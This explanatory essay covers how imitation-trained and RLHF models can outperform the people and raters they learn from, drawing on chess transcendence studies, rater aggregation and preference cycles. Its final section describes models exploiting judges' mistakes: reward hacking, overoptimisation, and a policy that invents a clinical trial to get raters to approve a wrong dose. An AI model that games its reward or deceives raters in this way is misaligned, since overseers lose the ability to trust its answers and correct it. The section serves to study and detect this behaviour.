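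In medical studies, panels sometimes outperform their best member and sometimes don't. Wolf and colleagues drew random panels of up to 15 from 101 radiologists who had independently read 182 mammograms. The panels outperformed even their best member, with most of the gain coming from the first nine radiologists. Single radiologists caught 76% of cancers on average, while panels of five caught 86% with about the same rate of false alarms. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports that panels reading spine images also beat their best member when their members were similarly accurate, but did worse when accuracy varied too much.

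*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found that groups of non-specialists diagnosed cases more accurately than individual specialists working in their own fields. A panel can therefore beat the best individual without having any outstanding members. The same effect is one explanation for chess models that outplay everyone in their training data.

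Combining similarly accurate raters can add little if their errors correlate. The nine models in Kohli's study had error rates between 28% and 36% on MNLI, but their panel was only 0.2 points more accurate than the best of them. Differences in accuracy can also outweigh the benefit of independence. Berger and colleagues had a person and a machine decide separately, with a second person breaking ties. This beat a majority of three people by 2 to 10 points, but the machine alone did better still in all six sets of decisions.

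Weighting the votes can keep weaker raters from lowering a panel's accuracy. For independent raters, Wolf and colleagues give each vote a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rater's accuracy. The rater with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.2 and the two with 60% accuracy get 0.4 each, so the best rater decides every case and the panel's accuracy rises from 79% to 90%. With accuracies of 75%, 70% and 70%, the weights are 1.1, 0.8 and 0.8, so the two weaker raters can together outvote the best one.

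These weights require a record of how often each rater was right. Such a record can exist for radiologists, because doctors eventually learn which patients had cancer. For advice or essays, a developer may have only the panel's verdicts to score raters against. The developer would then give the most weight to the raters who best reproduce the mistakes that panel members share.

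## Models that outplay everyone in their training data

A neural network can pool many people's decisions without an explicit vote. In the clearest demonstration, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained chess models to imitate weak players, and some of the models played far better than any player they had learned from. The models received no judgements, and the paper deliberately leaves RLHF aside, so this is evidence about pooling decisions, not about training on preferences.

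The definition of transcendence starts from a reward r(x, y) for giving output y in situation x, such as the chance of winning after move y in position x. R(f) is the average reward that a player or model f earns over a set of test situations. A model that learned from k experts, f_1 to f_k, transcends them if

R(model) > max R(f_i)

The model therefore has to beat the best person overall, but that person may still choose better in some positions.

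### Why copying everyone is not enough

A model that learns to predict moves ends up matching how often each move occurs in its data. With unlimited data, and every expert equally represented in every situation, its probability for each output is the average of the experts' probabilities:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) · Σ f_i(y|x)

According to the paper's Proposition 1, a model that draws its moves from this average can never beat the best expert. Drawing from the average amounts to picking a player at random and letting that player move. Because expected reward is linear in the probabilities,

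R(f̄) = (1/k) · Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i)

The last step holds because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. The crowd that guessed the weight of an ox avoided this limit because two wrong guesses can average to a right one. Chess moves can't be combined this way, since no move lies halfway between a rook move and a bishop move.

### Lowering the temperature

Language models have a setting called temperature, τ, which controls how strongly they favour their most likely outputs. The usual method is to raise every probability to the power 1/τ, then rescale them to sum to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and near zero the model almost always gives its most likely output.

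Suppose three players face a position in which move A wins and moves B and C lose.

| | Move A (wins) | Move B (loses) | Move C (loses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Player 2 | 40% | 5% | 55% |
| Player 3 | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Model at τ = 1 (the average) | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Model at τ = 0.5 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| Model at τ = 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0% |

The best player wins half the time, and the model at τ = 1 does slightly worse, as Proposition 1 implies. At τ = 0.5 the model is already better than all three players, because they agree more on the good move than on either bad one.

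Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the experts, though each expert splits one vote across several moves. If each had voted only for their most frequent move, A, B and C would have tied with one vote each.

A low temperature also magnifies shared errors, as expected from Condorcet's theorem. If all three players chose B 60% of the time and A 40%, a model at τ = 1 would win 40% of the time, and a model with τ near zero would almost never win. Under Proposition 2, therefore, lowering the temperature far enough produces transcendence exactly when a model that always gave its most likely output would beat the best expert.

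The paper proves that this condition holds in two simple cases. In one, a single expert knows the best move but sometimes moves at random. If the expert deliberately plays the best of 30 legal moves half the time and otherwise picks any of the 30 at random, the best move has a probability of about 52% and every other move about 2%. A model that always plays the most likely move then plays perfectly. So a model can outperform even a single demonstrator it imitates, if the demonstrator's mistakes are random and the temperature is low.

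In the other case, each expert plays perfectly in one kind of position and guesses in the rest. With three such specialists and 30 legal moves, the right move gets about 36% of the probability and each wrong one about 2%. The expert who knows the right move outweighs the other two only because they spread their guesses over all the legal moves. If both had learned the same wrong move, they would outvote the expert who knew the right one.

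### The chess experiment

For their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used games played on Lichess, a free chess site, between January and October 2023. They trained models with 50 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data contained only the text of the moves and the result, with no picture of the board or statement of the rules. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

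The researchers rated each model by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though elsewhere the paper puts the first model at about 1450. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 is expected to score about 93% against one rated 1000. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

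To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers used Stockfish to analyze 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. They compared each move it made at a temperature of 0.001 with 100 moves it might have made at a temperature of 1. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

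Most of the gain thus came from a small share of positions. This fits the way weak players often lose, by playing sensibly until they make one serious mistake. If different players make different mistakes, each mistake is rare in the data, and sampling at a low temperature removes it.

Zhang and colleagues also found that several language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures, which make their output less random. They didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so the result doesn't show that the models outperformed those people.

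### Too little diversity, or too little planning?

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed to surpass the players it was trained on because their moves were less diverse. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes them.

To check this, they measured how much players' moves varied in the same position, using the normalised entropy:

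H = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y) / log₂(number of legal moves)

The entropy H is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally common. Average entropy fell as the rating limit rose, which the researchers had predicted. In a separate simulation with five artificial experts, the model beat the best expert when the experts' errors differed enough and the temperature was low.

The entropy evidence is rather weak. The researchers could measure entropy only in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, which excludes most of the middle game. Entropy also rises when players are split between two good moves, where averaging their choices doesn't improve play. Two models reached about 1500 and the third did not pass 1500, so the network itself may have been unable to play much better than that, whatever its data. Training the same network on much stronger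 players would help show whether the limit came from the network or the data.

Other imitation models show a similar pattern with stronger players. Maia is a set of chess models that each imitate players of one rating. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues observed that every version played above its target level. They compared the weakest to "a committee of 1100-rated players" whose mistakes tend to average out. Later ratings on Lichess did not show this gain for every version. In 2024, the version that imitates players rated 1100 had a rating of 1582 in slow games, 482 points above its target. In 2026, the version that imitates players rated 1900 had a rating of 1686 in fast games, 214 points below its target. Lichess rates fast and slow games separately, so the two ratings aren't strictly comparable.

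Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, offer a different explanation, that strong players plan ahead and an imitator that picks a move without searching does not. They note that the strongest Maia model kept up with the players it imitated only in bullet chess, where people have almost no time to plan. In Go, programs that imitated top players had reached only the level of middling experts. When Jacob and colleagues let the chess and Go models look ahead before moving, the models became much stronger and predicted human moves more accurately.

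Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) later tested this on people in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. They trained a model called Allie on 91 million human games and had several versions of it play 7,483 games against 2,412 people. One version imitated a player rated 2500 and always chose the move it rated most likely. Against opponents rated around 2500, it performed at only 2260. Another version searched ahead, guided by Allie's own predictions of who would win, and performed at 2528.

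Allie had learned those predictions from the results of human games, so it didn't need a stronger teacher. Averaging can remove mistakes that players don't share, but it can't replace the calculation behind a strong player's move. This seems to be a better explanation than low diversity for why the gain disappears among experts, although both may contribute.

An imitator can also have information that its moves don't reveal. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a single model that imitates players at whatever rating the user chooses. They selected positions in which it blundered at the lowest setting but found the best move at higher ones. Retraining only its final layer raised its accuracy in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. Strong players' games were in the training data, so this was not a crowd effect, but it shows that a little extra training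 can get much better moves from a model that has been imitating beginners.

### Three routes past the experts

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up to the chess study, used simulated experts whose knowledge the researchers could control exactly. They made up thousands of facts about fictional people and places, gave each expert some true and some false beliefs, and trained small language models on what the experts wrote. Three of the four researchers had also worked on *Transcendence*, so this is not an independent replication.

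The paper distinguishes three ways to surpass the experts. The first, denoising, is the effect seen in the chess experiment, and it requires the experts' errors to be uncorrelated. A model trained on data from 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts, answered over 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

Selection works even when non-experts share a misconception, as long as people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Each would score 60% on a test with equal numbers of both. If each wrote half of the training text on each subject, a model that sampled from the average would also score 60%. But if each wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, the model would score 0.8 · 90%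 + 0.2 · 30% = 78%.

This model beats both experts at a temperature of 1. Proposition 1 doesn't rule that out, because it assumes that all experts contribute equally in every situation. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence of this kind requires

E[(r_x(a) − r_x(b)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where r_x(a) is expert a's expected reward on question x and g(a|x) is the share of the text on x that a wrote. In words, the better expert on a question must tend to write more about it. In the experiments, models became almost perfectly accurate with enough experts, even when each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more closely to their own subjects.

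Generalisation can let a model answer questions that no single expert can. For example, one expert might know who taught a composer and another where that teacher was born, but saying where the composer's teacher was born requires both facts. A model answered 34% of such questions correctly, against 20% for a simple shortcut based on which names appear together. Varying the wording of the training text raised the model's score to 37%, and letting it write out the intermediate step raised the score to over 60%. Generalisation requires facts that fit together consistently and enough worked examples of combining them. The number of examples limited this experiment because the experts could supply only 80,000.

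None of this shows that a model can discover something that nobody in the data knew even in part. Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call skill discovery, and Zhang and colleagues write that denoising is not evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert could not.

### Which of these can raters' judgements use?

In his 2023 essay, Cunningham lists five ways an imitator can beat people. Noise corresponds to denoising, and specialisation to selection. Interpolation, in which a model fills the gaps between different people's knowledge, is close to generalisation. The other two are tacit knowledge and better priors, meaning better assumptions about what patterns to expect.

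Comparisons are best suited to drawing on people's tacit knowledge, because they record what people can recognise rather than what they can produce. Cunningham sees a parallel in image generators, which build on models that match pictures to captions. Computers are about as good as the average person at recognising what is in a picture, but far better at making one on request.

A reward model trained on human judgements can also benefit from averaging out noise and from interpolation. Raters' random mistakes partly cancel when the model learns from thousands of choices. If one rater notices wrong doses and another notices confusing instructions, a model that learns from both can favour an answer that avoids both faults.

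Specialisation is harder to use with human feedback because people who write online choose their subjects, while raters usually judge whatever the developer assigns them. A lawyer's rating of a legal answer therefore counts no more than anyone else's, unless the developer sends legal questions to lawyers.

Better priors are the least certain to help. Cunningham imagines a model that learns from astronomical records and predicts where observers will see Venus by using a cycle no astronomer has noticed, but he knew of no clear example in a real language model. That model would learn from observations of the planet, whereas a reward model learns from raters' opinions, so better priors might only help it predict the raters' mistakes.

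RLHF and low-temperature imitation both average over many people and then maximise, and the resemblance can be made exact. The policy that best satisfies the RLHF objective, with its penalty for drifting from the starting model, gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_start(answer) · exp(r(answer)/β)

If the reward is the logarithm of π_start(answer), an answer gets a higher reward the more likely the starting model was to give it. The expression then becomes π_start(answer) raised to the power 1 + 1/β, which is the same as sampling from the starting model at a temperature of β/(1 + β). Low-temperature imitation is therefore equivalent to RLHF that rewards typical answers, whereas actual RLHF rewards the answers people prefer.

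The two rewards can favour different moves. Suppose 5% of players would find a queen sacrifice and 60% would make a routine capture, but 80% would recognise the sacrifice as better if they saw both. A low-temperature imitator of these players makes the capture. A policy trained on their comparisons can learn the sacrifice, as long as it sometimes tries it. If only 30% recognised the sacrifice as better, both methods would lead to the capture.

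## Collecting and combining preferences from many raters

RLHF raters rarely judge the same pair of answers. To get as many labels as possible, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one per comparison, so most pairs could not be decided by majority vote. Instead, the raters' judgments are combined in the reward model. Because the model fits every comparison with the same parameters, many similar pairs act as repeated tests of one preference.

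### How single labels add up

Suppose 1,000 pairs of medical answers all differ in the same way: one answer gives the correct dose and the other a wrong one. A different rater judges each pair, and raters choose correctly 70% of the time. A reward model that can recognise a correct dose needs only one number, w, for how much it adds to an answer's reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the value of w that fits the choices best is their log-odds:

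w = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85

The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the value that unlimited labels would give, is

1/√(n · p · (1 − p)) = 1/√(1,000 · 0.7 · 0.3) = 0.07

The estimate is 12 standard errors above zero, so the reward model will almost certainly rank the correct dose higher, even though each rater is wrong 30% of the time. A policy trained with this reward model can then choose the correct dose far more reliably than any of the raters.

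Now suppose the wrong answers are also longer, and 60% of raters always choose the longer answer. The other 40% still choose correctly 70% of the time. The wrong answer wins 60% + 0.4 · 30% = 72% of comparisons, which gives log-odds of 0.94 in its favour, again with a standard error of 0.07. The reward model therefore learns to prefer the wrong answer, and more labels from similar raters would shrink the standard error without correcting that preference.

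In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), researchers collected 60,000 labels on summaries and asked the raters only to ensure accuracy. The raters preferred sentences copied wholesale from the original text, so the models learned to copy.

A panel can also be smaller than its number of labels suggests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a team of about 40 contractors. If 40 people supply the 1,000 labels on doses, each judges 25 pairs. If the errors in one person's labels correlate at 0.1, those 25 labels are worth about 7 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.07 to 0.13. A standard error of that size is still small enough here, but it could hide a weaker preference.

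Rankings also inflate the number of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. These overlap heavily, since a rater who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons together as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, fitting quirks of its training examples that did not carry over to new ones. Processing all of a prompt's comparisons together solved the problem.

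A reward model trained on comparisons pooled across many pairs can also apply a pattern to cases where it doesn't hold. Stiennon and colleagues had raters improve existing summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, other raters preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 63% of the time. Raters generally liked longer summaries, and the reward model had probably overgeneralized this preference.

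### How often raters agree

In the InstructGPT project, raters agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed on 77.3%. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for how well models follow instructions, used 16 native English speakers with university degrees who had passed a qualifying test. Four of them judged each pair of responses, and their agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

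An agreement rate implies a level of accuracy only under strong assumptions. If every comparison has one correct answer and raters err independently with the same accuracy p, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Raters in the study by Stiennon and colleagues agreed 72% of the time. If they were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, each would be right about 83% of the time. Much less accurate raters could agree just as often if they tended to make the same mistakes.

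The researchers also tried a panel of three raters on comparisons that had enough labels. The panel's most common choice matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single rater. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, which by the formula means each of them is right 84% of the time. If the raters' errors were fully independent, the panel would have matched the researchers about 79% of the time, so the actual gain was close to the ideal. However, these figures come from different sets of comparisons and would not reveal a mistake that raters and researchers shared.

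Another test compared the reward model with a single rater and with a group of at least three raters, using pairs of summaries written by a small model trained only by imitation.

| Who chose the better summary | Agreement with a researcher | Agreement with another rater |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 77.7% | 68.6% |
| Reward model | 78.0% | 70.8% |
| Group of raters | 84.4% | 74.4% |

The reward model predicted an individual rater's choice about as well as one person did and less well than a group did. The standard errors are around two to four points, so this one test is not conclusive. But the group also did better than the reward model on the three other sets of summaries that the researchers examined.

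In the dose example, the reward model easily outperformed each rater. Real pairs differ in many ways at once, and a reward model has to learn from limited data which differences matter. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. If the trend for comparisons held, closing the 3.6-point gap to the group in the last column would take roughly ten times as many comparisons. The reward model had 6.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so a newer one might come closer.

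Agreement also tends to fall as the policy improves. Raters agreed 69% of the time about the small imitation model's summaries, but only 60% of the time about the larger RLHF model's, with a standard error of 6 points. Choosing between two good summaries is harder, and each label gives the reward model less information.

### More pairs or more labels per pair

A developer who can afford 1,000 labels could collect one label on each of 1,000 pairs or five on each of 200. Suppose the value of a correct dose varies from pair to pair with variance 1, because other features of the answers interfere, and a single label adds noise with variance 4.8, which is about what 70% accuracy implies. The variance of the estimate is then approximately

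1/(number of pairs) + 4.8/(number of labels)

The standard error is 0.08 with 1,000 pairs and 0.10 with 200 pairs. Repeating labels reduces only the raters' noise, while adding new pairs reduces both kinds of variation. One label per pair is therefore usually better for training a reward model, unless new pairs are expensive to produce.

Repeated labels are still needed to check the raters. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool, which let them measure agreement and give feedback. Repeated labels also make a better test set, since a reward model that judges correctly is scored as wrong when the label is mistaken.

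Removing uncertain labels or weak raters generally made the reward model less accurate when Stiennon and colleagues tried it. Labels that raters gave with low confidence were less useful than the others but still better than none, and leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not help. Gooding (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly found that reward models for summaries became more accurate when the training data covered a range of agreement between raters. A likely reason is that the reward model can learn from a divided vote that two answers are close in quality.

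### Experts or a crowd

By Condorcet's formula, the majority vote of five independent raters who are each right 70% of the time is as accurate as one expert who is right 84% of the time. The five raters are cheaper if the expert costs more than five times as much per label as one rater. This calculation fails when the raters share a mistake that the expert doesn't make, such as rewarding copied sentences.

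A third option is to train the raters. After the experience with copying, Stiennon and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and showed them examples of their disagreements. The raters then agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

Discussion raised agreement much more, to about 95% on the comparisons the researchers had talked over. Some of that rise may come from researchers pointing out each other's errors, and some from conformity. Discussion also makes their judgments less independent, so a mistake they come to share is harder to correct.

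### Binary or graded answers

Typical RLHF projects ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, but reduce the responses to "better", "worse" and sometimes "equal" before training the reward model, according to *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025).

To find out what this wastes, they asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, with answers on an 11-point scale. They then used two methods to predict the answers of 19 workers from those of some of the other 20. The first averaged the available answers and shifted the result towards the typical response. The second was a neural network that learned how each person's answers related to the group's.

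With five-point answers, the network needed about 10 people to match the average of 18, or 44% fewer. With binary answers, it needed about 17. A grade is more informative once the network knows the person who gave it. If someone who is usually harsh gives a mildly negative score, other people probably gave positive ones, but the network can infer much less from a plain "no" by the same person.

With loss functions closer to those used in RLHF, the saving on five-point answers fell to 29%. The network also had to learn from extra answers first, which reduced the overall saving to 20% in an example with 10,000 questions. Kagrecha and colleagues didn't train a chatbot, and they measured success at predicting a crowd's opinion, not at finding the truth. Meta dropped its strength-of-preference term for Llama 3, which also suggests that the practical benefit may be modest, although Meta used the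 grades differently.

### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

Agreement among raters can sometimes be used to estimate their reliability, so better raters can be given more weight without an answer key. The classic method, Dawid and Skene's from 1979, estimates the true labels and each rater's error rate together, as *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) explains. A simple version takes the majority vote as provisional answers, scores each rater's reliability by their agreement with those answers, and then uses a vote weighted by the scores to get better answers. It repeats the last two steps until the results stop changing.

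An example with three raters shows why this can work. Let a rater's skill be a = 2p − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If two raters err independently, and equally often in both directions, the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree equals the product of their skills. Suppose the raters' accuracies are 90%, 70% and 60%, so their skills are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The first and second raters agree 66% of the time, the first and third 58%, and the second and third 54%. The three products are therefore 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08, and a developer who knows only these can recover the first rater's skill:

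a₁ = √(0.32 · 0.16 / 0.08) = 0.8

Shared errors break this method. Suppose the second and third raters share a taste that makes them agree 70% of the time, without changing anyone's accuracy. The last product rises from 0.08 to 0.40, and the same calculation gives accuracies of 68%, 95% and 72% for the three raters. The best rater appears to be the worst because the other two often make the same mistakes.

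*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applied a related method to preference-based training, calculating the raters' weights from the correlations among all their labels. The paper simulated 100 crowds at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 members), with individual error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority in about 90% of crowds, usually by up to 4 points, and more accurate than the best individual in nearly all of them. The advantage was larger when the raters' abilities differed more.

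The researchers then trained simulated robots on labels from two crowds of 15 raters. In one crowd, weighting had removed about 4 points of error. Robots trained on that crowd's weighted labels did better on all three tasks than robots trained on its majority labels, and on two tasks they came close to the result with perfect feedback. Weighting made little difference with the other crowd, for which the two methods were about equally accurate.

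These simulated raters erred mostly at random, so we can learn little from the experiment about mistakes that raters share. The method also required every rater to judge every pair, which is the opposite of usual practice in RLHF. Many public preference datasets don't even record which rater gave which label.

Two other approaches need fewer repeated labels. Erskine and colleagues update their estimate of each trainer's reliability as feedback arrives, and ask for feedback only where the agent is unsure what to do. In early tests with simulated trainers, agents learned faster on most tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023), Xue, An and colleagues drew labels from 100 simulated raters of varying reliability. They limited how much the predicted rewards could vary, which kept contradictory labels from causing wild swings. They also combined several reward models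 according to each model's confidence. These steps recovered much of the performance lost to inconsistent labels.

### When disagreement is a matter of taste

All these methods assume that a rater who disagrees with the rest is probably mistaken, but the rater may want something else. Chhan and colleagues simulated a crowd in which 11 raters wanted a hopping robot to move forward quickly and 4 wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the estimated weights separated the two groups almost perfectly. A weighted vote would have treated the four as unreliable, even though they expressed their preferences accurately. Later the robot learned to do both, and the disagreement disappeared.

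Ordinary reward learning doesn't separate groups of raters. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when choices depend on a "hidden context", the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as the rater's income or interpretation of the instructions.

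The proof for a fixed set of answers is short. Let p(i, j) be the share of raters who prefer answer i to answer j, and suppose raters compare all pairs equally often. At the best fit, changing any reward slightly no longer reduces the loss, which requires for every answer i that

Σ_j p(i, j) = Σ_j 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

An answer's total share of wins, which is proportional to its Borda count, rises with its reward, r_i. An answer with more total wins therefore gets a higher reward than a rival with fewer, even if it loses to that rival head to head.

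Suppose raters compare three explanations of a diagnosis. Explanation A is technical, B is plain and C is very simple. Sixty percent of the raters rank them A, B, C, and the other forty percent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (technical) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B (plain) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
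| C (very simple) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A majority of raters prefers answer A to each alternative, but answer B receives the highest reward because every rater prefers it to answer C. If raters had never seen C, A would have received the highest reward. The developer's choice of which answers to compare can therefore change which answer is rewarded most, even if no rater's preferences change.

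B may still be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last. It is a sensible compromise if the majority finds it almost as good as A, but not if they find it nearly useless. Binary comparisons would be the same in both cases, because they don't record how strongly raters prefer one option to the other.

Binary comparisons can also underweight a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of students who want information about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for university. Suppose that mentioning the grants benefits the quarter of students who qualify by 10 points and irritates the others, who each lose 1 point. The average benefit is 0.25 · 10 − 0.75 · 1 = 1.75 points, but three raters in four would choose the answer that leaves the grants out.

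*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas in RLHF a language model can produce a vast range of answers, and that range shifts as the model trains. The model may therefore find an answer that was not among the original options and satisfies both groups, such as a technical explanation with a plain summary at the top.

### Preferences that go in a circle

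Sometimes no single ranking can represent what the raters collectively prefer. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, use a classic example with three equally large groups of raters. The first group ranks the answers A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

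Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show why a reward model cannot fit such a cycle. A two-thirds majority corresponds to a reward difference of log 2, or 0.69. Going round the circle, the differences should add up to 3 · 0.69 = 2.08. But for any three numbers,

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every answer the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair. If the data happens to leave out one pair, the fit has a clear winner, but only because of which pair is missing. The winner is A if no one compared A with C, B if no one compared A with B, and C if no one compared B with C.

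More raters don't solve this problem. Dong and colleagues cite a proof that, under general assumptions about preferences, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of raters grows. They also show that a more detailed reward model can make the problem worse. The cycle doesn't arise in a crude model that does not distinguish A from C, but a finer model has to fit three conflicting comparisons. In their experiments, which included ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate level of detail often fitted best.

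One alternative is to drop the single reward. Pásztor and colleagues train one policy to answer and another to improve on the answer it is given. In the cycle, the second policy would replace A with C, C with B and B with A, so a user would see their favourite within a few revisions.

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a jury of small reward models, each fitted to one person's choices. The models rank several candidate answers and vote, so the developer has to choose a voting rule openly. With the three explanations of a diagnosis, Borda count picks B, while the three other rules that Freedman tested (plurality, instant-runoff and Copeland's method) pick A. Freedman's main choice is instant-runoff, because adding near-copies of an answer, which language models often produce, doesn't change the winner. The experiments used simulated people, so they show that the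 voting rule can matter but not how often it would matter among real users.

### What "better than any rater" can mean

On a question with a correct answer, such as a medical dose, a model is better than a rater if it is right more often. When raters differ in taste, judging whether a model is better requires another standard, and several are possible.

One way to judge an answer is by how well it serves the whole group. Suppose the 60% of raters who like technical explanations would give answer A 10 points, B 9 and C none, while the other 40% would give B 10 points, C 5 and A none. A then averages 6 points and B 9.4. Raters in the majority who chose their own favourite for everyone would choose A. A model that offers B therefore chooses better for the group than most of the raters, though it can't predict any rater's own preferences better than that rater can.

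Another standard is the share of people who prefer the model's answer to a human's, but this is unreliable when majority preferences form a cycle. If one person writes A and the model writes C, two thirds of voters prefer the model's answer. If a second person writes B, that answer beats the model's by the same margin. The model's 67% win rate therefore depends on which human answer it is compared with, and doesn't establish that the model writes better than people do.

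A model can also give different answers to different people. In the cycle, any single answer leaves two thirds of the raters preferring something else, but a model that knew each user's group could give everyone their first choice. A panel that must agree on one answer cannot do that, however many experts it includes.

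## Detecting when a model exploits its judges' mistakes

A model trained on a panel's judgements can fall short of the panel in two ways. The reward model may give high scores to answers that the raters would reject, or the raters may approve wrong answers. Reinforcement learning makes both problems worse because it searches for whatever scores highest, and a mistake in an answer's favour raises the score just as quality does.

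### Reward-model errors and rater errors

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves it, and what score it earns in training. The reward model is wrong when its score doesn't match the rater's opinion, and the rater is wrong when they approve an incorrect answer or reject a correct one.

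Suppose the longer answer was usually the better one in a set of medical comparisons. The reward model may learn to favour length, and the policy may then write a ten-page answer to a question about a headache. The raters never saw one that long and would dislike it, so this is a reward-model error. If the policy instead invents a clinical trial to support a wrong dose and the raters believe it, that is a rater error.

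A developer can check whether a model is exploiting the reward model's errors or the raters' own by showing raters the answers that the reward model scores highest. If the raters reject them, the reward model is at fault, and the new verdicts can help correct it. If the raters approve them, the raters may still be mistaken, so the developer needs a check that doesn't depend on their opinion.

Adding raters can reduce the reward model's errors by supplying more comparisons, and it helps cancel out mistakes that differ from rater to rater. It can't remove a mistake that most raters share, and with more labels the reward model only learns that mistake more precisely.

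### The overoptimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured reward-model errors in isolation. Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced the raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the larger model's scores.

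They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. To measure how far each had moved the model, they used d = √KL, where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n selection,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

True quality Q, measured from the starting model's average, closely followed these formulas:

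- Best-of-n selection: Q = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: Q = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces quality. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

For best-of-n selection, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which means choosing from about 147 answers.

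| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The reward model's score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only that score would have no reason to stop at 147.

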